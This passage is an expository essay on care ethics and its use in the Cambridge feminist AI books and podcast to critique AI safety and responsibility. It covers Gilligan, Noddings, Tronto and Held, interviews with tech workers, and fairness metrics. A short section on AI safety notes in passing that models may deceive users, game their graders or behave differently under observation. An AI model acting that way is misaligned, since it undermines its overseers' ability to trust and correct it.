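# Care ethics and the critique of AI safety in the Cambridge feminist AI books and podcast

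## The books, the podcast and the ethics of care

*Feminist AI* (2023) and *The Good Robot* (2024) are collections of essays on artificial intelligence by feminist scholars, activists and people in the technology industry. Both books come from a small group of researchers at the University of Cambridge, who also produce a podcast called *The Good Robot*. Many of the contributors write about harms that AI systems already cause, such as those from predictive policing or from software that is supposed to read character from faces. Some also criticise AI safety, the research and policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of that criticism draws on care ethics, the view that morality starts from relationships of dependence and from the work of meeting particular people's needs. Psychologists and philosophers developed this view in the 1980s and 1990s, with children, patients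 and elderly parents in mind.

### The Cambridge project

Jude Browne, Stephen Cave, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney edited *Feminist AI*. Browne is a Cambridge professor, Cave directs the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Drage and McInerney are research fellows there. McInerney earlier published as Kerry Mackereth, so reviews and web pages credit the same work to either name.

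The book grew out of the Gender and Technology Project, which the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies ran with Cave's centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from October 2020 to October 2022, with funding from Christina Gaw. The Leverhulme Centre describes the project as a collaboration between academia and industry, and the list of contributors supports this description. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a chapter with a third contributor on the return of physiognomy (judging people by their faces), appear again in Drage and McInerney (2024), which lists Agüera y Arcas at Google Research and Mitchell as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The books' criticism of the industry therefore comes partly from people who have worked in it.

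*Feminist AI* has 21 chapters, on subjects as varied as killer robots, digital ageism and the history of the programming language Logo. Johnson (2025), in a review also titled *Feminist AI*, finds that a shared attention to power unites them. Only some are about care, such as Jennifer Rhee's chapter on digital assistants. Browne's chapter is about structural injustice, harm that many people produce by acting within ordinary rules and institutions, with no single culprit. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the bodies of thought behind its research on gender and AI, it names critical race theory, postcolonial and decolonial theory, Asian diaspora studies and crip theory (a radical branch of disability studies), but not care ethics. A feminist argument in these works therefore may not rest on care ethics.

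The 2024 book *The Good Robot* has 22 short chapters, most of whose titles complete the phrase "Good technology is...", for example with "messy", "intergenerational" or "slow (to scale)". The podcast of the same name has run since 2021. According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*, Drage and McInerney ask their guests what good technology is, whether it is even possible, and how feminism can help people work towards it. They let the guests explain what they mean by feminism. All six guests named by the Centre have chapters in the book, and nine of the book's contributors had already written for *Feminist AI*, so when the three works agree, it is often because the same people contributed to more than one of them.

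### AI safety and alignment

AI safety covers any research or policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Alignment, its best-known branch, is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims or values people intend. As of late 2026, these systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, often in teams. Alignment researchers study why training sometimes produces a model that deceives its users or learns to get high scores from its grader instead of doing the task, and how to train these habits out. Because these efforts may fail, other researchers work on oversight. They read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, examine its internal computations, and build monitors and closed environments that should work even if the model's aims are wrong. Evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.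 Policy specialists debate when a company should hold a model back and who should have the right to inspect it. Fear of human extinction motivates many of these people, though much of the work would make sense without it.

### From two children to a moral theory

Care ethics began with a problem about how to score interviews. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral development by giving young people dilemmas and rating their reasoning on a six-stage scale. People at the bottom of the scale understand fairness as getting what they need themselves, those in the middle as following their society's conventions, and those at the top as a matter of principles of equality and reciprocity. In one dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his wife's life, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

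*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a chapter reprinted from the 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares how two eleven-year-olds from the same class respond to the Heinz dilemma. Jake says Heinz should steal the drug to save his wife, because a life is worth more than money and the druggist can earn the thousand dollars from somebody else. He adds that a judge would probably agree, and describes the dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy says that Heinz should not steal, but that his wife should not die either. She reasons that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get the drug, so they ought to talk it out and find the money some other way. On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's answers are a mixture of stages three and four, and Amy's are a full stage lower.

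Gilligan argues that the interviewer misunderstood which question Amy was answering. Jake considers whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumes he must and considers how, with theft as one rather poor option. She thinks the druggist is wrong not to respond to a person in need, and that the remedy is to make him see that need. Gilligan calls Jake's reasoning a justice approach and Amy's an ethic of care. In Carse's (1991) summary, people reasoning from justice take an impartial viewpoint and derive particular judgements from universal principles, while those reasoning from care deny that impartiality is essential to morality and rely on their perception of people's needs and relationships.

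Two children cannot show how common either voice is, or whether it is linked to sex. Gilligan agrees, and presents the pair more to expose a problem of interpretation than to illustrate differences between the sexes. The case does show that Kohlberg's scale had no good place for an answer that rejects the terms of the question. A sceptic could fairly say that Amy dodges the puzzle, because the druggist has already said no, though in real life people can often ask again or ask somebody else.

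Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, built a full moral philosophy on relations of this kind, with a pair of people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", as its basic unit. The one-caring gives the other a receptive attention that Noddings calls engrossment, and her motives then shift towards his needs and projects, a shift Noddings calls motivational displacement. For example, a teacher who sets out to make a pupil who hates mathematics love it is projecting her own tastes onto him. A caring teacher tries to imagine hating the subject and asks what reasons such a person could find for learning it. The relation is incomplete until the cared-for receives the care and responds to it. Noddings also describes a Mr Smith, who pays for his mother's nursing home but may never visit or telephone. He has done something for her, yet most people would hesitate to say that he cares.

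Much caring needs no moral effort, as when a parent gets up for a crying child. When the desire to care is absent, Noddings derives the duty to care from the value people place on caring relations and from their wish to remain caring people. She gives principles only a small role, and she rejects the demand that a moral judgement should bind everyone in sufficiently similar circumstances, because she thinks human circumstances are rarely similar enough.

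For Noddings, obligation therefore extends only as far as the possibility of a response. A person must care for the stranger who turns up at the door, but "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa", because such caring could be completed only by abandoning the people to whom one is already bound. One may still choose to help. Chains of relation extend the duty somewhat, since a teacher stands ready to care for future students, who will take the place of present ones. Noddings concedes that the ethic looks "a bit mean" beside ideals of universal love, but replies that universal love is an illusion. This reply is insufficient, because even if nobody can be engrossed in the lives of a million strangers, people may still owe them something.

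### Care as politics

Noddings is wary of institutions for a similar reason. When a committee takes up somebody's need, "I must do something" becomes "Something must be done", and attention shifts from the person to the problem. The philosopher Maurice Hamington told Wisehart, in *A Spirit of Care with Maurice Hamington*, that Gilligan and Noddings had concentrated on pairs of people, but that later theorists widened the field to include political and economic questions.

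The political scientist Joan Tronto did much to widen care ethics. Tronto (2008), in *Defining Care*, an excerpt from the 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, objects to taking the mother and child as its starting point. Tronto argues that few societies have left child-rearing to the mother alone, and that a theorist who pictures care as something between two people will miss how a whole society distributes it. With Berenice Fisher, Tronto defines caring as "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" in order to make life there as good as it can be. They count people's bodies and selves as part of this world, along with the environment.

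Tronto limits this broad definition by excluding the pursuit of pleasure, the making of art, the marketing of products and, mostly, protection. Protection starts from the harm that others may intend rather than from what they need. Tronto was writing about armies and police, but the distinction is also relevant to AI safety. By this standard, researchers who contain a model because it might act against its makers are practising protection, while those who start by asking what the people exposed to a system need from it are closer to care.

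Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases, and Tronto pairs each with a moral quality. *Caring about* means noticing a need, such as when people weakened by AIDS may be unable to shop or cook, and it requires attentiveness. *Taking care of*, which Tronto later renamed *caring for*, means accepting the burden of meeting that need, as when an agency raises funds and recruits volunteers, and it requires responsibility. *Care-giving* is the physical work, such as bringing the meal, and it requires competence, which Tronto treats as a moral as well as a technical matter. In *care-receiving*, the person cared for responds, and the moral quality is responsiveness, which means taking that response seriously. For example, the person may want to feed herself, even though the volunteer would be faster. Tronto has since added a fifth phase, *caring with*, in which citizens share responsibility for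 care, and its qualities include plurality, communication, trust, respect and solidarity.

The scheme is most useful when the phases fall to different people. A nurse may notice something that the doctor in charge has missed, but have no standing to say so. A donor who gives money has taken care of a need, but someone else must still use the money to provide dinner. People with enough money or status can overlook hardships that don't affect them, a freedom that Tronto calls "privileged irresponsibility". In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) also names two vices of care: paternalism, in which carers assume that they know best what others need, and parochialism, in which they favour those closest to them. She disputes Noddings's advice to model institutions on the family, because family members can leave unspoken who holds power and what the care is for, while the staff and residents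 of an institution have to debate these questions openly.

### Impartialism and the place of justice

Impartialism is the view that moral judgement should give everyone's interests equal weight, whatever their relation to the person judging. Held (2004), in *Care and Justice in the Global Context*, describes a utilitarian and a Kantian form. In the utilitarian form, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare for everybody affected, and one's own child gets no extra weight in the sum. In the Kantian form, a principle is acceptable if free and equal persons, choosing impartially, could all agree to it. Such principles set limits, including individual rights, within which people may pursue their own ends. The two forms can conflict, because a utilitarian may have to sacrifice one person for a larger total, which a Kantian will refuse to do.

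Neither form forbids people to love their families. The political philosopher Brian Barry holds that one may favour friends when choosing presents, because a universal rule already allows it. Held (2006), in *The Ethics of Care*, objects that the claim of one's own child can bind a parent without the support of a general rule, and sometimes even against such a rule. Her objection rests on a relational view of persons, in which ties to other people partly make us who we are, and adults can think and act as if they were independent only because a network of others makes it possible. She is criticising individualism, the habit of treating separate, self-sufficient persons as the basic units of moral choice and responsibility. Individualists tend to consider only the selfish person and humanity as a whole, and to overlook the parent who acts for herself and her child together.

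Everyone was once a helpless infant who depended on care, but a parent may still have to justify putting her child's small want before a stranger's desperate one. Held argues that care is probably the most fundamental value, because families have long provided care without justice, while no child would survive to receive justice without care. But something can be necessary for justice without taking priority over it, as food is. Held herself treats justice as a distinct value with priority in law, gives care priority among family and friends, and allows that care ethics may lack the resources to deal with questions of justice.

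Some feminists feared that care ethics would push women back into the traditional role of looking after children. Noddings gave them reason to worry by calling an ethic of caring "characteristically and essentially feminine", though she added that men could share it and left open whether women in fact reason this way more often. Held answers that care ethics must include the equality of women and examine who does the care labour, the paid or unpaid work of meeting people's needs. Praising care without considering the people who do it for low wages or none adds to their exploitation.

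The case of Mr Smith's mother shows how the three philosophers differ. Noddings would ask whether her son, or anyone else in the home, really attends to her. Tronto would ask who decided what she needs, whether anybody consulted her, and who looks after the aides' own children during the night shift. Held would ask much of this and add that the mother has rights, which the home must respect even when nobody there feels warmly towards her. A critic of an AI company can get little from Noddings's 1984 book if the people harmed are strangers to the engineers, because the obligation it describes weakens with distance. Noddings later wrote about what a caring society would be like, but Tronto's phases fit such a case from the start. The critic can use them to ask who noticed a need, who took responsibility for it, and whether those on the receiving end had any say.

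## What the books and podcast say about care

"Care" has three meanings in these works, and an argument about one may not apply to another. In *Feminist AI*, Apolline Taillandier writes about care as a way of reasoning, and Jennifer Rhee writes about it as labour. Shannon Vallor, a guest on the podcast, treats care as the purpose of technology.

### Care as a way of reasoning

Taillandier's chapter, "AI in a Different Voice", is named after Gilligan's book. It looks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s, where the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the mathematician Seymour Papert studied how children and students learned to program, often in Logo, a language Papert had helped design for schools. Johnson describes the chapter as a study of an early attempt to create feminist coding. Kimberlyn Harrison, another reviewer, says Taillandier returns to Logo because it shows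 potential for a feminist theory of knowledge in AI.

Turkle and Papert (1992) argue in *Epistemological Pluralism and the Revaluation of the Concrete* that programming courses put capable people off computers by teaching that there is only one correct way to think. Lisa, an 18-year-old poet in a Harvard course, preferred writing her own small procedures to taking ready-made ones from a library, because she wanted to know what every part of her program was doing. Her teachers told her to use "black boxes", code that a programmer can use without looking inside. She gave in and got good grades, but called this her "not-me strategy" and began to dismiss the computer as "just a tool". In a survey of 37 women in a local computer society, 17 had changed their style to suit the fashion. The article gives no matching figure for men, so the survey can't show that women faced more of this pressure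 than men.

Lisa's teachers were what Turkle and Papert call planners. A planner divides a problem into parts, designs a module for each and fits the modules together. A bricoleur (French for a handyman who makes do with whatever is in the house) starts with something small that works, looks at it, and then decides what to change. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had used the word to contrast what he saw as the concrete science of traditional societies with the abstract science of the West. Turkle and Papert found the same contrast among programmers in Boston.

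Their "classic bricoleur" is Alex, a nine-year-old boy who wanted to draw a skeleton in Logo. A Logo program steers a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves around the screen. A planner would have written separate procedures for the head, body, arms and legs. Alex put in the bones one by one and retyped the same instructions wherever he needed them. He had considered procedures but thought they would force him to decide too early how to divide up the body. He might prefer, for example, to group the two hands together instead of each hand with its arm. The repetition was "worth the extra typing" because it helped him keep track of where he was in the pattern. He took a similar approach to building a Lego robot. Most children attached wheels to the motor, but Alex had noticed that the motor vibrated, so he laid the wheels flat as shoes and let the vibration shuffle the robot along.

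Turkle and Papert used Gilligan to explain why such work gets low marks. They compare Jake's answer to the Heinz dilemma with a black box that produces a verdict once the right algorithm is set up. Amy keeps the druggist, the wife and their relationships in view and moves them around until something fits, much as Alex does with his bones. Kohlberg ranked her below Jake because she would not take the last step to abstraction, and a teacher of structured programming would mark Alex down for the same reason. Kohlberg's scale drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking matures from the concrete to the formal, but Turkle and Papert reply that formal reasoning "is not a stage, but a style".

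Their best evidence for this is that some bricoleurs are very good. Anne, a fourth-grader who loved painting, wanted a flock of coloured birds to vanish and reappear. The usual method is to store each bird's colour as a variable, turn the bird invisible and recall the colour later. Anne knew this method but chose to cover each bird with a sky-coloured screen, as a painter covers a mistake. Her classmates had combined moving shapes only side by side, never one on top of another. Turkle and Papert also interviewed computer science graduate students who were highly skilled bricoleurs. One, Lorraine, solved hard problems by imagining what the components felt like, and asked to stay anonymous because "it sounds stupid". These cases refute the claim that only beginners work this way. They do not show that bricolage works as well as planning on a large project with many programmers, where Turkle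 and Papert accept that planning makes sense.

It is less clear that any of this is care. Turkle and Papert say that Gilligan was mainly interested in the character of a morality, while "our concern is with the mode of thinking". They regret that Gilligan later left justice to Kohlberg and kept care for herself, because this made her work seem to be only about ethics, when they wanted it to challenge the prestige of abstract thought in general. Alex's skeleton doesn't meet anyone's needs. A bricoleur could write missile guidance software, just as a planner could write an excellent hospice rota. The two voices share a reluctance to abstract from the particular case, but that is only one part of care ethics.

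The other half of what Turkle and Papert call the "soft" style is a little closer to care ethics. They take it from Evelyn Fox Keller's study of the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who felt while working on chromosomes that she was down among them and that they were her friends. This resembles Noddings's engrossment, but the relation is incomplete because chromosomes cannot respond with gratitude or objection.

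The style also fits today's AI awkwardly. Turkle and Papert welcomed what they called emergent AI, including networks of neuron-like units, because it relied on many interacting elements instead of a list of rules. Such networks now dominate the field, and they are far more opaque than the library procedures that Lisa disliked. Bricoleurs also want transparency mainly in programs they have written themselves. They are happy to learn about someone else's program by watching how it behaves, as they would get to know a person, whereas planners want to take it apart first. A safety researcher who refuses to trust a model before examining its internal computations is a planner in this respect, and seems right to be one when the model may behave differently under observation.

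### Does the style belong to women?

The obvious objection is that this ties a way of thinking to gender. Turkle and Papert found that 14 of 20 schoolgirls favoured the soft approach, compared with four of 20 schoolboys. Among college students in a first programming course, nine of 15 women and four of 15 men favoured it. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap among the children, but it would produce a gap at least as wide as the one among the students about one time in seven. The cases were also not a random sample. Turkle and Papert used those for which they had enough material on both personality and programming style, and they mention no check by anyone who did not know the child's sex.

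They hedge the claim, writing that the elements of the soft style do not always go together and that the link with gender is looser still. They consider the statistics less important than why schools and universities value one style over the other. The split was sharpest in a wealthy, mostly white private school in the American South, where they thought traditional upbringing would favour control in boys and negotiation in girls. That points to upbringing rather than nature. But they also offer a psychoanalytic account, in which a boy must separate from his mother more sharply than a girl does and so grows up more comfortable with distance. The article has no test to decide between the two explanations.

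The case for letting Alex, a boy, program in his own way does not depend on a link between style and gender. But Turkle and Papert also wanted to explain why women stayed away from computing, and that explanation does need the link. If men and women were equally likely to be bricoleurs, a course that punished bricolage would be unfair to many students but not especially to women. If the link is real, a teacher who has heard of it may start to expect it, and the six girls who did not favour the soft approach would then seem to be thinking like boys. The sensible response is to offer both styles to everyone and stop predicting who will choose which. This keeps most of the argument about teaching but loses much of what made it feminist.

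Logo's history is another reason not to treat the language as naturally caring. In *Contentious Others*, a related paper, Taillandier explains that Logo began at MIT's AI laboratory within a libertarian, anti-authoritarian education project, and that its supporters later recast it as a tool against patriarchy. Researchers at Edinburgh were more sceptical, stressing that social structures produce differences, especially between the sexes, and that this limited what a programming language could change. Ames (2018), in *Hackers, Computers, and Cooperation*, also finds individualistic and anti-authority strands in the Logo project. Alex negotiates with his materials but hardly at all with other people, so a libertarian could admire him as easily as a care ethicist could.

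### Care as labour

Rhee's chapter, "From ELIZA to Alexa", starts from care labour. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing the user's statements as questions. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, plays music, sets reminders and answers when spoken to. Johnson lists the chapter's themes as digital assistants, reproductive labour and care, and names it as one of four chapters that would be especially useful in the classroom. Feminists use the term "reproductive labour" for largely the same work as care labour, to stress that it keeps people able to live and work from day to day. A machine with a patient voice that does part of this work is therefore doing a job that has long fallen largely to women.

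Race is a large part of that history for Rhee. Her earlier book, *The Robotic Imaginary*, covers caring machines and the relation of AI to domestic labour. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) recounts her reading of the film *Ex Machina*, in which Ava, a white female robot, rebels against the man who built her. The abuse and deaths of Asian and black female robots make her escape possible. Similarly, when a household pays to avoid chores, somebody else may still be doing the work, out of sight and for less money.

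A film can show what people imagine a servant to be, but only studies of actual workplaces can show what happens to a care worker's wages when her employer installs a voice assistant. If a machine takes over the reminders, an aide might have more time for each patient, or her manager might decide that she can look after twice as many. Rhee's theme gives a reason to ask who gains. Her reading of *Ex Machina* rests more on race and labour than on care ethics, although Held has a similar worry about the people who do the care labour.

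Rhee's title sets automated care against "the Otherwise of Radical Care". In feminist writing, radical care usually means the care people organise for one another when the market and the state have failed them, such as neighbours cooking for the sick or taking turns minding children. Unlike with a voice assistant, the people who give care and those who need it can agree on the terms together, and may later swap roles. The difficulty with radical care as an alternative to automation is that the neighbours are usually unpaid and often tired. Unless people also ask who does the work, radical care could reproduce the arrangement it is meant to replace.

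### Care as the purpose of technology

Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, appeared on *The Good Robot* in February 2024. She says that feminist theory "isn't my area of specialty" and describes herself as a virtue ethicist, someone who judges conduct by the character traits people develop through practice, such as courage or honesty. Still, feminist care ethics has been one of her main approaches since about 2006, when she began studying robots. At the time, engineers expected to build machines that would lift patients, take people to the toilet and stop them falling in corridors. Vallor says that those robots still do not exist, and that chatbots offering therapy have entered care settings instead.

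Vallor's main argument begins with infants. Human babies are helpless for so long that, from the beginning, families needed tools and techniques to keep them alive. Vallor concludes that technology is as fundamental to goodness as care is, and that it has drifted from its original meaning as an instrument of care. The first part is hard to deny, but it does not show what technology is for. People have also long made weapons, most of which Tronto would class under protection. Even if every early tool had been used to care for a child, a modern company would need another reason to return to that purpose. Vallor's reason is that she thinks the harms of the present technology industry probably outweigh its benefits, and that nobody could defend the way those harms are distributed. In the episode, she supports this with only a broad sketch of the damage done by social media.

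Vallor uses Aristotle to explain how technology became separated from care. Aristotle thought that craftsmen, like women, should be excluded from citizenship. Vallor finds the reason in his text, which describes craftsmen as "providers of necessary services". They mend, feed, shelter and warm people, and much of this work, along with many of its techniques, began in the home. Philosophers often trace this kind of contempt instead to Plato, who ranked eternal ideas above things made of changeable matter. On Vallor's reading, Aristotle separated the people who meet needs from the people who hold power, and put women and toolmakers together in the first group. She wants to end this separation, so that politics has to deal with care and technology regains its connection to human needs.

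Vallor explains well why Aristotle looked down on both groups, but the link to the home is weaker than she suggests. In the *Politics*, Aristotle separates slaves, who do necessary work for an individual, from craftsmen and labourers, who do it for the community. He also holds that citizens need leisure to become virtuous, and a man who works all day at a bench has none, whether or not a family could use what he makes. The passage therefore supports Vallor's claim that Aristotle excluded people because they met needs, but it does not show that he thought of a shoemaker's work as a kind of domestic care.

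Vallor's worry about automation follows from her virtue ethics. If people acquire virtues by practising them, a machine that takes over a practice may also stop people from acquiring the virtue. She asks on *The Good Robot* what would happen to our capacity for care if we automated the care of "our children, for our parents, for our pets". She offers no study of families who have tried it. The answer probably depends on the task. She describes the lifting robots of the early 2000s as a way to make it easier for people to look after a relative, and a daughter who no longer hurts her back may well become more patient. A chatbot that listens to her father's stories every evening is different, because it replaces the listening she would have practised. Practice doesn't always improve people, though, since years of caring without a break can also make them resentful.

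A care ethicist would notice that the worry is mostly about the carer, though the person receiving care may have preferences too. Some people would rather have a machine help them in the bathroom than a stranger, or even a son. In the episode, Vallor acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether care is one virtue among others or virtue ethics belongs inside care ethics, and she does not choose a side.

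### Care and violence

McInerney, who was interviewing her on *The Good Robot*, was more cautious about care itself, calling it a "contested" concept. She credited feminist writers with showing how little society values care labour, and with imagining gentler societies built on care. But she added that a growing body of feminist and critical race theory connects care with violence, and mentioned humanitarian care as an example. Another is conservation, where saving one species often means harming another. A ranger might care for an island's seabirds, for instance, by poisoning the rats that threaten them.

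Vallor answered the other half of the question, about how technology had changed, but didn't address this point. It is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to make care the purpose of AI. An old woman's family might see software that watches her in her flat all day as excellent care, while she sees it as an intrusion. Noddings would tell the carer to attend to the woman more closely. This helps when she is the only person affected, but not when a carer must choose between the birds and the rats, or when two patients need the same nurse. The carer then also needs a principle about whose needs come first, which brings back the questions of justice that Held kept apart from care.

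### The missing care ethicists

Vallor and McInerney discuss feminist care ethics at some length in the episode, but neither names Tronto, Held or Noddings. The episode's reading list on the *Good Robot* website consists of two books by Vallor. Turkle and Papert cite Gilligan's 1982 book and a later essay for her account of how people reason, but they don't cite Tronto, Held or Noddings either. This is partly because Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* and Held's *The Ethics of Care* had not yet been published, though Noddings's *Caring* had been in print for eight years.

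Johnson's and Harrison's reviews of *Feminist AI* do not mention the three either. They mention theorists such as Donna Haraway, Lauren Berlant, Karen Barad and Ruha Benjamin, who write about technology, emotion, science and race. A review can name only a few of the writers cited in 21 chapters, so this is weak evidence about the chapters. The omission weakens the Vallor episode, at least. Tronto's account of paternalism and parochialism would have given both speakers a way to say when care goes wrong, and McInerney's examples raise Tronto's question about who decides what somebody needs.

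## Individual responsibility and the impartial viewpoint

In 2020 and 2021, Drage, McInerney and Browne also asked AI practitioners and other staff at one multinational technology company whom they hold responsible when something goes wrong with AI. In two papers published in 2024, they draw on these interviews to argue that responsibility for AI cannot rest on individual engineers. They start from the premise that many people shape a system over several years, so its effects rarely trace back to one decision. Their argument also needs the premise that blame requires someone who caused the harm and could have acted otherwise. If there is often no such person, a company that wants fewer harms has to change how its staff work together.

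### What the engineers said

The researchers found that the company's business and AI systems changed so often that any settled idea of who was responsible soon went out of date. It was also hard to get engineers to take responsibility for the dull maintenance that keeps a system working, and personal and organisational barriers stopped people from taking ownership of a product and its effects. The researchers recommend that companies replace a static model of responsibility with response-ability, the capacity to notice and answer for the effects of one's work over time. They also want firms to "revalue care and maintenance practices" and to build wider cultures of responsibility instead of relying on individuals.

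The advice about maintenance is the closest to care ethics, since Fisher and Tronto's definition of care includes maintaining and repairing the world. Pendergrast and Pendergrast make the same link in *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*, writing that bringing an AI system into the world creates a responsibility for its care. But looking after software matters little unless people depend on it, and a well-maintained system can still harm them. Response-ability comes from outside care ethics, mainly from feminist theorists of science such as Haraway.

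The companion paper, *Tech workers’ perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, covers what the staff saw as the most pressing ethical problems. The word "bias" confused them. To a statistician it means a systematic error, while in a newspaper it usually means prejudice, so two engineers can agree to remove bias from a model and then do different things. The staff also didn't necessarily see what diversity programmes had to do with developing AI. The paper treats this as a weakness in the company's ethics work, though interviews can't show how much such programmes change the products. The staff were worried about "legacy systems", old and unwieldy software that somebody has to monitor and maintain and that gets in the way of newer, more ethical products.

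The interviews took place at one company before ChatGPT's release. They show that these problems occur and how the people involved describe them, but not how common the problems are, because another firm may have fewer old systems or better records of who runs them. To test the recommendations, researchers would need to compare teams, for example before and after their managers began to reward maintenance.

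Other studies suggest that the company was not unusual. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, interviewed 27 AI engineers across industry, open source and academia. They assembled systems from modules that many other people had worked on, and often didn't think that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, who assigned responsibility to powerful organisations, users and the systems themselves, and accepted a limited share. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a review, finds that responsibility is divided among developers, clinicians, institutions and regulators, which makes it hard to say who is at fault when a patient is harmed. The premise about many hands is well supported.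 But engineers have an interest in saying that others are responsible, and an interviewer can't easily tell an honest description from an excuse.

### Harm without a culprit

Browne's chapter in *Feminist AI* rests on the work of the political theorist Iris Marion Young, not on care ethics. Young's best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live where rents are lower, further from her job, and then learns that the new landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Everyone she deals with has acted lawfully and nobody wishes her ill, yet she may end up homeless. Young concludes that the liability model, which looks back for a guilty party, is no use here. On her social connection model, everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it together,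 and those with more power or privilege bear more of that responsibility.

Browne (2025) acknowledges in *The Problem of Structural Injustice* that Young did not write about governing technology, but uses Young's theory to explore the limits of a politics based on liability. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, a later chapter of the same book, Browne (2025) concludes that tracing liability does not work for structural injustice, which is too complex and amorphous. AI could produce harm of this kind. One firm might sell software that screens tenants and another software that recommends rents. Each product could be sensible on its own, but together they could make it harder for Sandy to find anywhere to live.

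This is a good argument about cases like Sandy's, but it doesn't show that most harm from AI is like hers. If managers know that a chatbot encourages some users to hurt themselves and release it anyway, they have made a decision, and it would be wrong to call the result merely structural. Michael Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, makes a similar complaint about engineers. People have long avoided responsibility by blaming the gods or fate, and engineers can blame "technology" or "the organization". Davis distinguishes at least nine senses of responsibility. For example, a storm is responsible for a flood because it caused it, while the person responsible for the damage may be the one who has to pay for it. Engineers can also take responsibility in advance for a decision and its consequences, and Davis argues that doing so is rational and that nothing in the technology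 prevents it.

### An old model that nobody owns

Suppose a bank still uses a model it trained seven years ago to block fraudulent card payments. The model often blocks payments from people who have recently changed their names, many of them newly married or divorced women. Its developer has left, her team no longer exists, and three newer products rely on its scores. Several people know about the fault, and each assumes fixing it is somebody else's job.

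In Tronto's scheme, care starts with noticing. Staff on the bank's telephone line hear about blocked cards every day, but if they have to log the calls as "customer error", no engineer will see the pattern. Somebody then has to take responsibility for the problem, which in practice means a manager gives the model an owner, a budget and some time. Tronto's demand for competence matters in the next phase, the repair, because a hasty patch could let real fraud through or disrupt the three products that use the scores. Afterwards the bank has to find out from customers whether the repair helped. They may say they most wanted a number to ring where a person could unblock the card. Tronto's fifth phase, caring with, extends beyond the bank to whether customers or a regulator should have a say when the bank pays for new products year after year and leaves the old ones alone.

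Tronto's scheme covers what callers tell the telephone staff and whether customers think the problem has gone away, and an engineering department's register of who owns what records neither. A sceptic could fairly object that accepting the job and doing the repair require no moral theory, since any well-run department keeps such a register without one.

The example also counts against part of what Drage, McInerney and Browne recommend. The bank's culture may explain why the model went without an owner for so long, but fixing the problem includes making one named person answerable for it. They are right that it would be unfair to blame her for a fault she inherited, but that doesn't make individual responsibility the wrong idea, because she can take responsibility for the model in Davis's sense without being guilty of anything.

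### Is there a neutral measure of fairness?

If the new owner wants to show that the repaired model treats everyone fairly, she needs a measure of fairness, and some feminists deny that a neutral one exists. *Feminism confronts AI* (Wajcman and Erin Young, 2023) is mainly about why women are still under-represented in technology jobs and how gender has shaped the technology. According to Johnson, Wajcman and Young argue that the bodies and experiences of the people who make a technology affect what they make, so supposedly neutral tools are not neutral. They then criticise computer scientists who try to reduce bias as if there were an "objective" measure of fairness, or even of data. Such a measure would require what Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere". This argument about knowledge comes from feminist studies of technology and doesn't depend on care ethics.

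A small calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whom a model flags as likely to default. In one group of 100 people, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In both groups the model flags 80 per cent of the defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default. It flags 50 people in the first group, ten of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. The first group has 50 reliable borrowers and the second has 80, so a reliable borrower's chance of being wrongly refused is 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

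Better engineering would not necessarily remove the gap. The rate of wrongful refusals equals h × (1 − q)/q × p/(1 − p), where h is the share of defaulters the model catches, q is the share of flagged people who would default, and p is the group's default rate. If h and q are the same for both groups but p differs, the rates of wrongful refusal must also differ, unless the model never flags a reliable borrower or never catches a defaulter. Somebody therefore has to choose which figures to make equal.

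All of these figures also take the default rates as given, and none shows whether people in the first group pay higher rents or get worse jobs. *Algorithmic fairness and structural injustice* uses Iris Marion Young's theory to argue that fairness metrics come from ideals of distributive justice and leave out structural injustice. Technologists may still prefer the metrics. In a separate study based on 75 interviews, Widder found that ethics work had gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers, while work based on lived experience had not.

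Even if the lender has to choose a measure, some choices can be less partial than others. An impartialist could ask her to imagine belonging to one of the two groups without knowing which, and to decide which mistake she would most want to avoid. This is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Resseguier and Rodrigues (2021), who do draw on care ethics, object in *Ethics as attention to context* that the veil hides race, gender and economic status, and that such abstraction leaves AI ethics badly equipped to deal with inequality. But Rawls's veil hides only which position a person will occupy. People behind it still know that societies can be unequal, so they would worry about ending up at the bottom.

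Resseguier and Rodrigues also mention facial recognition systems that work best for white men and poorly for black women. Anyone who calls this unfair is comparing error rates on a single scale and assuming that a mistake about a black woman counts as much as a mistake about a white man. That is an impartial standard, and the feminist complaint would be weaker without it. Resseguier and Rodrigues want to keep such standards, and they propose attention to context as a complement to principles.

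### Held's argument

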